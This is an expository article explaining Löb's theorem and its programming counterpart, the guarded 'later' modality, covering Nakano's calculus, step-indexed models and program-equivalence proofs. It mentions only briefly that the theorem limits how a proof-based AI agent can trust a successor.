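# Löb's rule in guarded recursion and program verification, and what it shows about self-trusting AI agents

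## What is Löb's theorem, and why would a programmer want a rule of that shape?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it already proves P. The logician Martin Löb published it in 1955. Since about 2000, computer scientists have used a rule of the same shape, with "true one step later" in place of "provable", to give types to recursive programs and to verify concurrent software. In the theory of AI agents, the theorem is an obstacle, because it prevents an agent that acts only on what it can prove from proving that the proofs of an equally strong successor are sound.

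### Provability inside a formal system

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in it is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a rule, so a machine can check it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. The notation S ⊢ P means that the system S proves P.

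Peano arithmetic is about numbers and has no words for sentences or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that being a correct proof becomes an arithmetical property, like being prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this property to define the provability predicate, which holds of a number x when some number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with number x. Applying the predicate to the number of a particular sentence P gives a new sentence of arithmetic, □P, which expresses that P has a proof in S. The sign □ is called the provability box.

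Löb's theorem relies on three facts about the box, called the derivability conditions. Their names here come from *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025).

- **Necessitation:** if S ⊢ P, then S ⊢ □P. Whatever S proves, S also proves to be provable.
- **Distributivity:** S ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does the conclusion, and S proves this.
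- **Internal necessitation:** S ⊢ □P → □□P. S proves that if P has a proof, then "P has a proof" has one too.

Necessitation is a rule about what S in fact proves. It differs from the implication P → □P, which would mean that every truth has a proof, and which arithmetic does not prove in general. It is also easy to confuse with internal necessitation, but Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, warns that internal necessitation, the third condition, does not follow from necessitation, the first. To establish necessitation, one takes an actual proof of P and shows, line by line, that S can verify each step. Establishing internal necessitation requires carrying out the same kind of argument inside S, for an arbitrary number p that is only assumed to code a proof of P.

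That step takes most of the work in this subject. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and the later paper he promised with the details never appeared. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (Beklemishev and Shamkanov, 2016) traces the first detailed proof to a monograph by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who formulated conditions on the proof predicate to organise the long argument. Löb later restated the conditions in terms of provability alone. A proof detailed enough for a computer to check is still long. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) reports a complete one in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. The AI model Claude wrote all of its roughly 50,000 lines.

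### The proof

Given these conditions, the proof of Löb's theorem takes ten lines. It starts from a sentence ψ that S can prove equivalent to □ψ → P ("if ψ is provable, then P"). We can construct this self-referential sentence in arithmetic by substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the sentence we get by replacing the variable in formula number m with the number n. Now take the formula "if sentence number sub(a, a) is provable, then P", with a as its variable, and let k be its code number. Replacing a with k gives ψ, the sentence "if sentence number sub(k, k) is provable, then P", whose own code number is sub(k, k). The diagonal lemma generalizes this construction to any property in place of "if provable, then P".

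Suppose, then, that S ⊢ □P → P. S proves each of the following:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from the left-to-right half of line 1 by **necessitation**.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 2 by **distributivity**.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 3 by **distributivity** again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by **internal necessitation**.
6. □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P, from line 6 and the hypothesis □P → P.
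8. ψ, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by **necessitation**.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any P, and the hypothesis is first used in line 7. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) makes the middle lines easier to follow by first reasoning outside the system. If S proves ψ, then S proves □ψ by necessitation, and since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P, S proves P. Lines 2 to 6 repeat this argument inside S, and line 6 is its conclusion. Löb lists five conditions, but his main proof uses only the three above. He uses the other two to establish internal necessitation.

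Löb's title refers to a problem that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. If S ⊢ H ↔ □H, then S ⊢ □H → H, so S ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. Löb's first version covered only Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general statement now called Löb's theorem.

Everyone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic also accepts that whatever it proves is true. This is the soundness schema, □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves an instance of this schema only when it also proves P itself. For instance, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic therefore does not prove the conditional "if Peano arithmetic proves the strengthened finite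 Ramsey theorem, then that theorem holds".

### Consistency, and how much depends on the conditions

Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥, such as 0 = 1 in arithmetic. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "no contradiction is provable", which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this, S proves ⊥. So a consistent system that satisfies the derivability conditions does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The derivation is short because the hard part is showing that a system satisfies those conditions.

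S must also prove the conditions; it is not enough for the predicate to pick out the right sentences. In a variant due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser, a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. In a consistent system the extra clause excludes nothing, since no sentence has both a proof and a refutation. Yet an exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) is to show that Q, a very weak fragment of arithmetic, proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Q has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code number n, and Q can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a code number larger than n, so it would not count under Rosser's definition.

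Gödel's theorem does not forbid this kind of "consistency" proof, because Rosser's predicate fails some of the conditions. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, constructed three Rosser predicates that satisfy several of the conditions, and used them to show that some sets of conditions are too weak for some versions of the theorem. Bailitis and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to shorten the proof of Löb's theorem by assuming a form of Church's thesis, roughly that arithmetic can represent every function definable in their proof assistant. The assumption gave them a predicate true of exactly the theorems. That was enough to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not Löb's theorem, which depends on what the system proves about the predicate.

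One more variation leads towards programming. Löb ended his paper with a paradox, again at the referee's suggestion. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A was. The argument has the same structure as the ten lines above, with "true" in place of "provable". The step from "P is true" to P is always valid, so the hypothesis of line 7 is available for every P, and every sentence follows. The paradox doesn't arise for provability because □P → P can't be assumed for every P.

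### Proofs as programs

The same form appears in programming through the Curry–Howard correspondence, also called propositions as types. A type describes the kind of value a program yields, such as a number, a list, or a function from numbers to lists. Under the correspondence, each proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so A → B is both an implication and the type of functions from A to B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. The contradiction ⊥ is the empty type, which has no values. Proof assistants such as Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) use this idea to check a proof by checking that a program has the required type. Such a system is consistent exactly when no program has the empty type.

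Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, read □X as the type of source code for programs of type X. A function of type □X → X is then an interpreter, because it takes a program's source code and returns the program's value. Under this reading, if every program in a language terminates and Löb's theorem holds for the language, you cannot write an interpreter for the language in the language itself.

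Now for recursion. A recursive program is one that calls itself, like the usual definition of the factorial: the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1. Language theorists often pack all such self-reference into one operator,

fix : (A → A) → A, with fix f = f (fix f).

The function f describes one step of the recursion and takes as input the finished program, which it may call. For the factorial, f takes a function g and returns the function that maps 0 to 1 and each positive n to n · g(n − 1). The equation for fix then passes the finished factorial to f as g.

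As a program this is unremarkable. Read as a logical principle, though, the type (A → A) → A means that if A implies A, then A holds. A always implies A, and the proof is the identity function λx.x, which returns its input unchanged and so has type A → A for every A. Hence fix (λx.x) has type A for every A, including ⊥, and the logic is inconsistent. Gratzer (2025), in slides for *A modal deconstruction of Löb induction*, "proves" that recursive equations are cool by applying fix to the identity function.

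Running this proof never finishes. By the equation for fix, fix (λx.x) unfolds to (λx.x)(fix (λx.x)), which is fix (λx.x) again, and so on without end. In an everyday programming language this is just a program that hangs, since nobody reads its type as a theorem, but in a proof assistant it is a proof of everything. Löb's paradox has the same fault. Gross and colleagues write out "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" as a program that has to evaluate its own text, and the evaluation never finishes. Löb's theorem is also closely related to fix. Krishnaswami (2016), in *Löb's theorem is (almost) the Y combinator*, wrote the theorem's proof as a program and observed that erasing the boxes leaves the Y combinator, the classic way of obtaining fix from plain functions. The next section discusses how the Y combinator is typed.

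### The guarded rule

Giving up recursion would be a serious loss. Gratzer calls recursive equations the bedrock of denotational semantics, the study of programs as mathematical objects, which people would like to carry out inside proof assistants. Some self-reference is also safe. *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (Clouston and Goré, 2015) gives the example of an infinite stream of zeros, defined as a 0 followed by the stream itself. The stream never ends, but a program can compute its hundredth element in finitely many steps, because each round of the definition produces a 0 before it refers back to itself.

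A proof assistant can try to recognise good definitions by their syntax, accepting a self-reference only directly beneath a constructor, here the operation that puts an element at the front of a stream. Clouston and Goré note that such checks do not always work well with higher-order functions. For example, "0, followed by the result of adding 1 to every element of this stream" yields 0, 1, 2 and so on, but "0, followed by this stream without its first element" never yields a second element. In both, the self-reference sits beneath the constructor as the input of another function. Whether the definition works depends on how that function behaves, which cannot be seen from the definition's outward form.

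The alternative is to put the information into the types. The guarded fixed-point operator has the type

(▷A → A) → A.

The type ▷A, which computer scientists pronounce "later A", describes a value of type A that becomes available only one time step from now. The ▷ makes a recursive call usable only after the definition has done some work of its own.

The false proof now fails to type-check, because the operator requires a function from ▷A to A and the identity function can only take ▷A to ▷A. Useful definitions still type-check. Møgelberg and Paviotti (2019), in *Denotational semantics of recursive types in synthetic guarded domain theory*, take a stream of numbers to be a number now together with a stream later. The constant stream of n is then the fixed point of the function that takes a later stream x and returns the pair of n and x. There is also an operation next, of type A → ▷A, since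 anything available now is also available later. With it the unfolding equation becomes fix f = f (next (fix f)). The system must not have a general function from ▷A to A, because applying the operator to it would again produce a value of every type.

Read as logic, the operator's type is (▷P → P) → P, the strong Löb rule. It looks like Löb's theorem written as a single implication, with ▷ in place of □. Hiroshi Nakano, who introduced the ▷ modality in 2000, cited provability logic as his inspiration. But ▷ and □ obey different laws. P → ▷P holds, while P → □P does not hold in general, and Clouston and Goré point out that provability logic has only the weaker principle □(□P → P) → □P.

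The practical difference between the logical and programming versions is how easy the premise is to obtain. In arithmetic, a system proves □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves. Logicians therefore mostly use Löb's theorem in its contrapositive form: if the system does not prove P, it also cannot prove that P is true if provable. In guarded recursion, programmers routinely write premises of the form ▷A → A. Such a premise is the body of a recursive definition, and the rule turns it into a finished program.

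## What did Nakano's calculus change about recursive types?

A recursive type is one that occurs in its own definition. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number together with another list of numbers. Some useful definitions contain a negative self-reference, which means the type appears to the left of an arrow, as the input of a function. If a type system allows negative self-references freely, every type has a program, so the system is useless as a logic.

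### The trouble with negative self-reference

The Y combinator is the program

Y = λf.(λx.f (x x)) (λx.f (x x)).

The Y combinator contains no recursive call. The repetition comes from x x, which applies x to itself. If x has type X and x x has type A, then x must be a function from X to A, so X = X → A. If the system accepts this equation and f has type A → A, then λx.f (x x) has type X → A, which is X. Applying this term to itself gives a result of type A, so Y has type (A → A) → A, the same type as fix, which makes the logic inconsistent. A simpler program, (λx.x x)(λx.x x), also has type A for every A, and it evaluates to itself in one step. Read as a proposition, X = X → A is the sentence from Löb's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then so is A".

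One remedy is to forbid negative self-reference. *Type Inference for Nakano's Modality* (2014) attributes a restriction of this kind to Mendler and notes that it rules out fixed-point combinators and the "binary methods" of object-oriented programming, which take another object of the same kind as input.

*A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications* (Nakano 2017) gives an example with binary methods. It represents each natural number as an object with an addition method, which takes another number object and returns an object for the sum. The type Nat of these objects contains a function from Nat to Nat, so it refers to itself negatively. We can add x and y by calling x's method on y or y's method on x. The successor of x is an object whose method, given y, adds x to the successor of y. This works if the addition calls x's method. If it instead calls the method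 of the successor of y, then adding y to the successor of x requires adding x to the successor of y, which again requires adding y to the successor of x. The two ways of adding have the same type in an ordinary type system, but replacing the first with the second makes the program run forever.

### The modality and its rules

In *A Modality for Recursion* (2000), Nakano proposed a logic that permits negative self-references without the contradiction. The logic adds a modality ▷, which Nakano called the approximation modality. Its types are type variables, function types A → B, delayed types ▷A, and recursive types μX.A, where μX.A is the type X that satisfies X = A.

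A recursive type μX.A is legal only if every X in A stands under a ▷, except where X doesn't affect the meaning. So μX.▷X → A is legal, but μX.X → A is not. X may occur on either side of an arrow. *Discussing "A modality for recursion"*, a commentary on the 2000 paper, gives the example S = S → Bool, where Bool has two elements. No set solves this equation, because a set always has more functions into Bool than it has elements. But S = ▷S → Bool is legal, since each stage of S depends only on the stage before. MacQueen, Plotkin and Sethi had already interpreted recursive types by such stages in the 1980s. Nakano's contribution was to leave the stage numbers out of the types and keep only the ▷.

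The calculus also has subtyping. A ≤ B means that every program of type A also has type B. Two of the rules concern ▷:

- **Delay:** A ≤ ▷A. This takes the place of the operation next.
- **Distributivity:** ▷(A → B) ≤ ▷A → ▷B. A function that arrives later can turn an input that arrives later into an output that arrives later.

Subtyping changes a program's type but not the program, so ▷ never appears in the program text and Y is written exactly as before.

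### Typing the Y combinator

Fix a type A, let X be the recursive type with X = ▷X → A, and assume f : ▷A → A. To type λx.f (x x), assume also that x : ▷X.

1. x : ▷X, by assumption.
2. x : ▷(▷X → A), from step 1 by unfolding X.
3. x : ▷▷X → ▷A, from step 2 by **distributivity**.
4. x : ▷▷X, from step 1 by **delay**.
5. x x : ▷A, applying x as typed in step 3 to x as typed in step 4.
6. f (x x) : A, applying f to step 5.
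7. λx.f (x x) : ▷X → A, which discharges the assumption about x.
8. λx.f (x x) : X, from step 7 by folding X.
9. λx.f (x x) : ▷X, from step 8 by **delay**.
10. (λx.f (x x)) (λx.f (x x)) : A, applying step 7 to step 9.
11. Y : (▷A → A) → A, which discharges the assumption about f.

This is the strong Löb rule, and here it isn't an axiom. It follows from the two subtyping rules and the recursive type X.

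If we remove every ▷, the definition of X becomes X = X → A, which is not a legal type, so the derivation can't start. If we keep X but try to derive the ordinary type (A → A) → A, f has type A → A. Steps 1 to 5 still work, but step 6 fails because x x has type ▷A and f takes an input of type A.

A rule ▷A ≤ A would let every step go through, but it would also give the identity function the type ▷A → A, which would bring back the inconsistency of fix. Together with delay, the rule would make ▷A and A the same type, so the condition on recursive types would no longer exclude anything.

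The calculus has one safe rule for removing a ▷. If a program has type ▷A under assumptions that all begin with ▷, then it has type A once we remove one ▷ from each assumption. So a program without free variables that has type ▷A also has type A. This rule is about what the calculus derives, and it doesn't provide a function of type ▷A → A inside the calculus. Necessitation differs from the implication P → □P in the same way.

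### How close this is to Löb's proof

The derivation follows the proof of Löb's theorem nearly line by line. The type X, with X = ▷X → A, corresponds to the sentence ψ, which is equivalent to □ψ → P. Step 3 matches distributivity for the box, and step 4 matches internal necessitation. Step 6 uses f where Löb's proof uses the hypothesis □P → P. Because of this correspondence, writing Löb's proof as a program and erasing the boxes gives Y.

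The match is only "almost" exact because of step 9. In provability logic, we may box a conclusion only if everything it depends on is boxed too. The term λx.f (x x) depends on f, so the boxed program must start from a boxed f, of type □(□P → P). Its result is also boxed, so the program has type □(□P → P) → □P. Löb's own proof instead meets this condition by supposing that the system has already proved □P → P. Nakano's delay rule applies to any term, whatever it depends on, which is why Y gets the stronger type (▷A → A) → A.

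The boxed program is also longer. In x x, x is both the function and its input, so the program has to open the box around x to use it as a function and close it again to use it as the input. In Nakano's calculus, the corresponding operations happen in the types, in steps 2 to 4.

### What a type guarantees

Programs that hang can still have a type. The recursive type μX.▷X, which Nakano writes ⊤, is legal, and every program belongs to it. Several other types, such as ▷⊤ and B → ⊤, are equivalent to ⊤, and checking a type's syntax is enough to recognise them.

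For every other type, Nakano proved a convergence theorem: if M has type A, under any assumptions, and A is not equivalent to ⊤, then M has a head normal form. This means that M evaluates to a term

λx₁…λxₘ. y N₁ … Nₙ,

where m and n may be zero. The outermost shape of the result is then settled, but the terms N₁ to Nₙ may still need evaluation. Since (λx.x x)(λx.x x) never reaches such a form, its only types are those equivalent to ⊤.

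A stronger theorem covers the inner terms. A position in a type is positive if it lies to the left of an even number of arrows (possibly zero), and negative otherwise. If A has no type equivalent to ⊤ in a positive position, and the assumptions have none in a negative position, then every Nᵢ also has a head normal form, as do the terms inside it at every depth.

Evaluation may still go on forever. The combinator Y meets the conditions of the stronger theorem, and its result is the endless term λf.f (f (f …)). Nakano's third theorem guarantees a finished result if neither A nor any assumption contains ▷. The derivation itself may use ▷ and recursive types.

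With ▷ in the definition of Nat, the two ways of adding x and y no longer have the same type. Calling x's method requires x now and y only later, while calling y's method requires y now. In the definition of the successor, the successor of y comes from a recursive call, so it is available only later. The version that hangs is the one that calls that successor's method, and it now fails to type-check.

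For recursive functions on numbers, Nakano extends the calculus with types that mention numbers. One example is John McCarthy's 91 function, which returns x − 10 if x is above 100 and otherwise returns f (f (x + 11)). The result is 91 for every n up to 100, and Nakano gives it the type of the number 91 under 101 − n copies of ▷. To verify this, we may assume it for the recursive calls, as long as f itself is under one ▷. If n ≤ 90, the inner call, on n + 11, gives 91 under 90 − n copies, plus one for f, which makes 91 − n. The outer call, on 91, adds 101 − 91 = 10 copies, for a total of 101 − n. It needs no extra copy for f, because f is available no later than its input. The numbers from 91 to 100 work similarly.

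Computing f(n) takes 2(101 − n) recursive calls, so the count is not a running time. The modality also doesn't make it easier to see why a program terminates, because someone still had to find the expression 101 − n. Nakano acknowledges this and says the benefit is that one can reason about convergence from the types of a program's parts, without tracing how those parts run.

A program should also keep its type when it is evaluated, a property called subject reduction. In an earlier paper, Nakano conjectured that two systems without the converse of distributivity had this property, but the conjecture was wrong. If h y has type ▷B, then (λx.λg.g x)(h y) has type ▷((B → C) → C). One step of evaluation turns it into λg.g (h y), which does not have that type in those systems. The 2017 calculus fixes this by making ▷(A → B) and ▷A → ▷B equal. The required type then equals ▷(B → C) → ▷C, and λg.g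 (h y) has this type by distributivity.

### The logic of the types

If we ignore the programs and keep only their types, the calculus becomes a modal logic. Nakano describes it as corresponding to an intuitionistic, or constructive, version of provability logic, and gives it a Kripke semantics. A Kripke model consists of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds can be reached from which in one step. ▷A holds at a world if A holds at every world one step away. In Nakano's models, no sequence of steps goes on forever, and whatever holds at a world still holds after a step. The converse of distributivity depends on a further condition, which limits how the steps may branch.

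Nakano proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- Some program has type B under assumptions of types A₁, …, Aₙ.
- The logic derives B from A₁, …, Aₙ.
- In every such model, B holds at each world where A₁, …, Aₙ all hold.

The step from the third condition to the second is the completeness theorem. It implies that if a type has no program, then the type, read as a formula, fails in some model. In a 2001 follow-up paper, Nakano proved that the logic is decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether a given type has a program.

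### Finding the types automatically

The 2000 paper left open the separate problem of determining whether a given program has a type, and *Discussing “A modality for recursion”* describes the answer as still in considerable doubt because of Nakano's unusual subtyping. The program text doesn't show where ▷ is used, so an algorithm has to work out where each ▷ belongs.

The standard method of type inference gives every part of a program an unknown type and solves the resulting equations. *Type Inference for Nakano's Modality* shows how this method fails on Y. For x x, it finds a recursive type of the form X = ▷X → B and gives x the type X, with no ▷ in front. So λx.f (x x) gets the type X → C. This is correct, but Y applies one copy of the term to another, and the method then has to fit ▷X where the right-hand copy requires X. The right-hand copy needed the type ▷X → C, which is also correct,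 but no substitution for the unknowns can produce it from X → C.

The draft solves this by adding insertion variables, placeholders that mark where a ▷ may go. The method can then infer ιX → C, where ι is a placeholder, and replace ι with ▷ when the other copy requires it. For Y, it infers the expected type, (▷A → A) → A. Programmers can leave out all type annotations, but the inferred types become more complicated because each one must represent a whole family of Nakano's types.

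Most later systems dropped this kind of subtyping and require programmers to write the delays into the program with operations such as next. The type checker no longer has to infer where the delays go, but Y and other ordinary programs need extra operations before they type-check.

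## Why is the rule sound when truth is counted in steps?

The strong Löb rule is sound because ▷P holds for n steps whenever P holds for n − 1 steps. The rule therefore amounts to induction on the number of steps.

### Propositions as sets of numbers

In a step-indexed model, a proposition is true or false at each natural number n, the step index. A proposition P holds at n if n further steps of computation can't show it to be false. For example, if a program crashes on its eighth step, "this program never crashes" holds at the indices 0 to 7 and fails from 8 on.

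A program that is safe for n steps is also safe for any smaller number. So the set of indices at which a proposition holds is downward closed, which means that if it contains n, it contains every number below n. We can simply define a step-indexed proposition as a downward-closed set of natural numbers. The contradiction ⊥ is the empty set, and a proposition is valid if it contains every number. Bergwerf (2022), in *Circular lists in Iris ∗ deduction rules of ▷*, gives these definitions for the modality and for implication:

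- ▷P always holds at 0, and it holds at n + 1 if P holds at n.
- P → Q holds at n if, for every k ≤ n, either P fails at k or Q holds at k.

To prove that (▷P → P) → P is valid, we show for every n that if ▷P → P holds at n, then so does P.

- **Index 0:** ▷P holds at 0 by definition, so P holds at 0.
- **Index n + 1:** Suppose ▷P → P holds at n + 1. By downward closure it also holds at n, so P holds at n by the induction hypothesis. Then ▷P holds at n + 1, and therefore P does too.

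When we use the rule, we don't have to prove a base case separately, because a proof of P from ▷P already covers index 0, where ▷P is trivially true (Biernacki and Polesiuk 2017, *Logical Relations for Coherence of Effect Subtyping*).

Bergwerf also describes the model by counting. A downward-closed set is determined by how many numbers it contains, possibly infinitely many. The count of ⊥ is 0, and ▷ adds 1 to a finite count. P → Q is valid if the count of P is at most the count of Q, and otherwise it equals Q. If P has a finite count p, then ▷P has the larger count p + 1, so ▷P → P equals P. If P has an infinite count, P and ▷P → P are both valid. So in this model, assuming ▷P → P is equivalent to assuming P.

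### Why ▷P → P is not an axiom

The table shows where ⊥ holds after zero, one and two applications of ▷.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| ▷⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ▷▷⊥ | true | true | false | false |

At index 0, ▷⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so ▷⊥ → ⊥ fails there. Truth is downward closed, so the implication fails at every other index too. A logic for this model therefore can't have ▷P → P as an axiom for every P.

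The statement ▷ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n copies of ▷ in front, holds at exactly the indices below n. It is therefore not valid for any n, so a logic whose rules are sound for the model cannot prove it for any n.

However, removing a ▷ from a valid statement is safe. If ▷P holds at every index, then it holds at n + 1 for every n, so P holds at every n. Nakano's rule for programs without free variables works for the same reason.

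The table also shows why the definition of implication has to cover smaller indices too. At index 1, both ▷⊥ and ⊥ are false. If the definition covered only the current index, ▷⊥ → ⊥ would be true at 1 but false at 0, so it would not be downward closed. The strong Löb rule would also fail at 1, because ▷⊥ → ⊥ would be true there while ⊥ is false.

### From explicit indices to a modality

Step indices came into program verification before the modality did. *An Indexed Model of Recursive Types for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and McAllester, 2000) is about proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a machine-checkable proof of its safety. In the foundational version, the proof may assume only a fixed foundation of mathematics, such as higher-order logic, so it must define every type it uses and prove that type's properties. Earlier models of types for machine code were either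 too complex or too weak, because they lacked general recursive types.

Unfolding a recursive type can make it larger, so we can't define which values belong to it by induction on the type. A step-indexed model instead defines what it means for a value to have a type for n steps. A value has a recursive type for n + 1 steps if its contents have the unfolded type for n steps. This definition is not circular, even if the type grows, because the number of steps decreases with each unfolding. A value has the type outright if it has the type for n steps for every n.

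The drawback of counting steps is the arithmetic it adds to proofs. In *Logical Step-Indexed Logical Relations* (Dreyer, Ahmed and Birkedal, 2011), Dreyer and Ahmed recall that calculations with indices had obscured the substance of their earlier proofs.

In *A Very Modal Model of a Modern, Major, General Type System*, Appel, Melliès and colleagues (2007) replaced much of this arithmetic with a modality. They credit the idea to Nakano and present their model as a semantics for Gödel–Löb logic, the modal logic of provability. According to the commentary *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”*, the symbol ▷ and the name "later" come from their paper.

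Their model covers programs that change memory. It replaces the single number with worlds, each consisting of a step index and a list of the types of the memory cells in use. A later world has a smaller index, and ▷P holds in a world if P holds in all later worlds. Since the index can't decrease forever, the same kind of induction shows that if P follows from ▷P, then P holds in every world.

The modality also removed a circularity in the definition of worlds. A type is a set of world-value pairs, but a world contains types. No sets satisfy both definitions, for the same reason that no set solves Nakano's example S = S → Bool. Appel and colleagues noticed that reading a memory cell takes a step, so the cell's contents only need to have the right type later. A world with index n then depends only on what types contain at indices below n.

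Appel and colleagues used the Löb rule to check machine code that contains loops. Γ states, for every address in the program, what the registers must contain for a jump to that address to be safe. In a loop, the safety of each address depends on the others. The checker therefore assumes ▷Γ and verifies each instruction separately. Executing an instruction takes one step, so ▷Γ is enough to guarantee that the next address is safe. Once every instruction passes, the Löb rule gives Γ without the assumption, so the program is safe for any number of steps. They verified the soundness of this method in Rocq.

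In this model, P → ▷P can fail, because a statement about memory may stop being true when the memory changes. Implication also depends only on the current world. According to the commentary, the model therefore supports the Löb rule for statements that hold in every world, but not the implication (▷P → P) → P.

### A proof with and without indices

Dreyer and colleagues developed LSLR, a logic for proving that two programs are equivalent. Two programs are equivalent if replacing one with the other inside any larger program never changes whether the larger program terminates. In LSLR every proposition is downward closed, so P → ▷P and the strong Löb rule both hold.

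One of their examples uses a type T with a negative self-reference. A value of T is a wrapper around either the unit value, which carries no information, or a function from T to T. The function copy rebuilds such a value:

- If the wrapper contains the unit value, copy returns a wrapped unit value.
- If it contains a function g, copy returns a wrapper around λy. copy (g (copy y)).

The claim is that copy is equivalent to the identity function, id. Structural induction on the input can't prove this, because a function from T to T is not built from smaller values of T.

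With explicit indices, we first define when two programs or values are related for n steps, where only removing a wrapper counts as a step.

- **Programs** are related for n steps if, whenever the first finishes within n steps, the second also finishes and their results are related for the steps that remain.
- **Functions** are related for n steps if, for every k ≤ n, they take inputs related for k steps to outputs related for k steps.
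- **Wrapped values** are always related for 0 steps, and they are related for n + 1 steps if their contents are related for n steps.

We then prove by induction on n that id and copy are related for n steps:

1. Take inputs x₁ and x₂ that are related for m steps, with m ≤ n. If m = 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise their contents are related for m − 1 steps, and we need the same for the contents of x₁ and copy x₂.
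2. If the contents are unit values, this is immediate. If they are functions g₁ and g₂, we must relate g₁ to λy. copy (g₂ (copy y)) for m − 1 steps.
3. Take inputs y₁ and y₂ that are related for k steps, with k ≤ m − 1. Since k < n, the induction hypothesis relates y₁ to copy y₂ for k steps.
4. Then g₁ y₁ and g₂ (copy y₂) are related for k steps.
5. If g₁ y₁ finishes after i steps, the two results are related for k − i steps. Since k − i < n, the induction hypothesis lets us apply copy to the second result.

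This shows that copy terminates wherever id does. The other direction needs a similar proof.

In LSLR, write a ~ b for "a and b are related". The same argument becomes:

1. Assume ▷(id ~ copy), as the Löb rule allows.
2. Take inputs x₁ ~ x₂. By the definition of T, their contents are related under a ▷, and we need to relate the contents of x₁ and copy x₂ under a ▷.
3. Remove the ▷ from the goal and from both assumptions.
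4. If the contents are functions g₁ and g₂, take y₁ ~ y₂. Then y₁ ~ copy y₂, so g₁ y₁ ~ g₂ (copy y₂), and therefore g₁ y₁ ~ copy (g₂ (copy y₂)).

The Löb rule replaces the induction on n, and step 3 replaces the checks that k and k − i are smaller than n. The assumption id ~ copy stays under a ▷ until we reach the contents of the wrapper, so we can't use it too early. Step 3 is sound because ▷Q follows from ▷P whenever Q follows from P. LSLR also has a symmetric form of the relation, so one proof covers both directions.

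Dreyer and colleagues wrote out both kinds of proof for another example, a pair of objects that store a flag, one as a Boolean and the other as an integer. The explicit proof uses five nested indices, and the LSLR proof uses none. The LSLR proof doesn't use the Löb rule directly, but it relies on a general rule about evaluation that they had proved with the Löb rule.

Removing a ▷ only from an assumption is unsound. The first published version of LSLR, from 2009, contained three unsound rules, and the faulty proofs of two of them required this step, inferring that a program finishes from the assumption that it finishes later. The inference fails only at the lowest index where anything can be false, just as ▷⊥ → ⊥ fails at index 0 in the table. The original proof about copy used one of these rules. The corrected proof must establish before step 3 whether x₂ contains a unit value or a function,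 using the ordinary typing rules.

LSLR also can't prove everything internally. Suppose e₁ ~ e₂, and e₁ finishes after removing n wrappers. The logic then proves only that e₂ finishes under n copies of ▷, and it has no general rule for removing them. Dreyer and colleagues therefore argue in the model, where the statement under the n copies holds at every index. They choose an index large enough to use up all n, and conclude that e₂ really finishes. This is an adequacy theorem. Such a theorem is proved outside a program logic and guarantees that what the logic derives about a program is true when the program runs.

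### From truth values to types

So far, the step-indexed model covers only statements. Guarded recursion also applies ▷ to types of data, such as streams, which need more than a truth value at each index.

The topos of trees is a model in which a type X is a sequence of sets X(0), X(1), X(2), … with a restriction map from each X(n + 1) to X(n). *Guarded recursive types* (Gratzer and Guatto, 2025) describes an element of X(n) as the result of computing a value for n steps. The restriction map discards the last step. For the type Str of streams of numbers, we can let Str(n) be the set of lists of n + 1 numbers, with a restriction map that drops the last number.

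A function from X to Y consists of a function from X(n) to Y(n) for each n. Applying these functions before or after the restriction maps must give the same result. For streams, this means that the first n + 1 elements of the output depend only on the first n + 1 elements of the input. Removing the first element of a stream is not a function from Str to Str, because computing n + 1 elements of the output takes n + 2 elements of the input.

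The modality ▷ shifts the sequence by one place, so (▷X)(n + 1) is X(n), and (▷X)(0) is a set whose only element is ∗. Removing the first element is a function from Str to ▷Str, since it turns a list of n + 2 numbers into a list of n + 1. The operation next, from X to ▷X, is defined at index 0 by sending everything to ∗, and at index n + 1 it is the restriction map from X(n + 1) to X(n).

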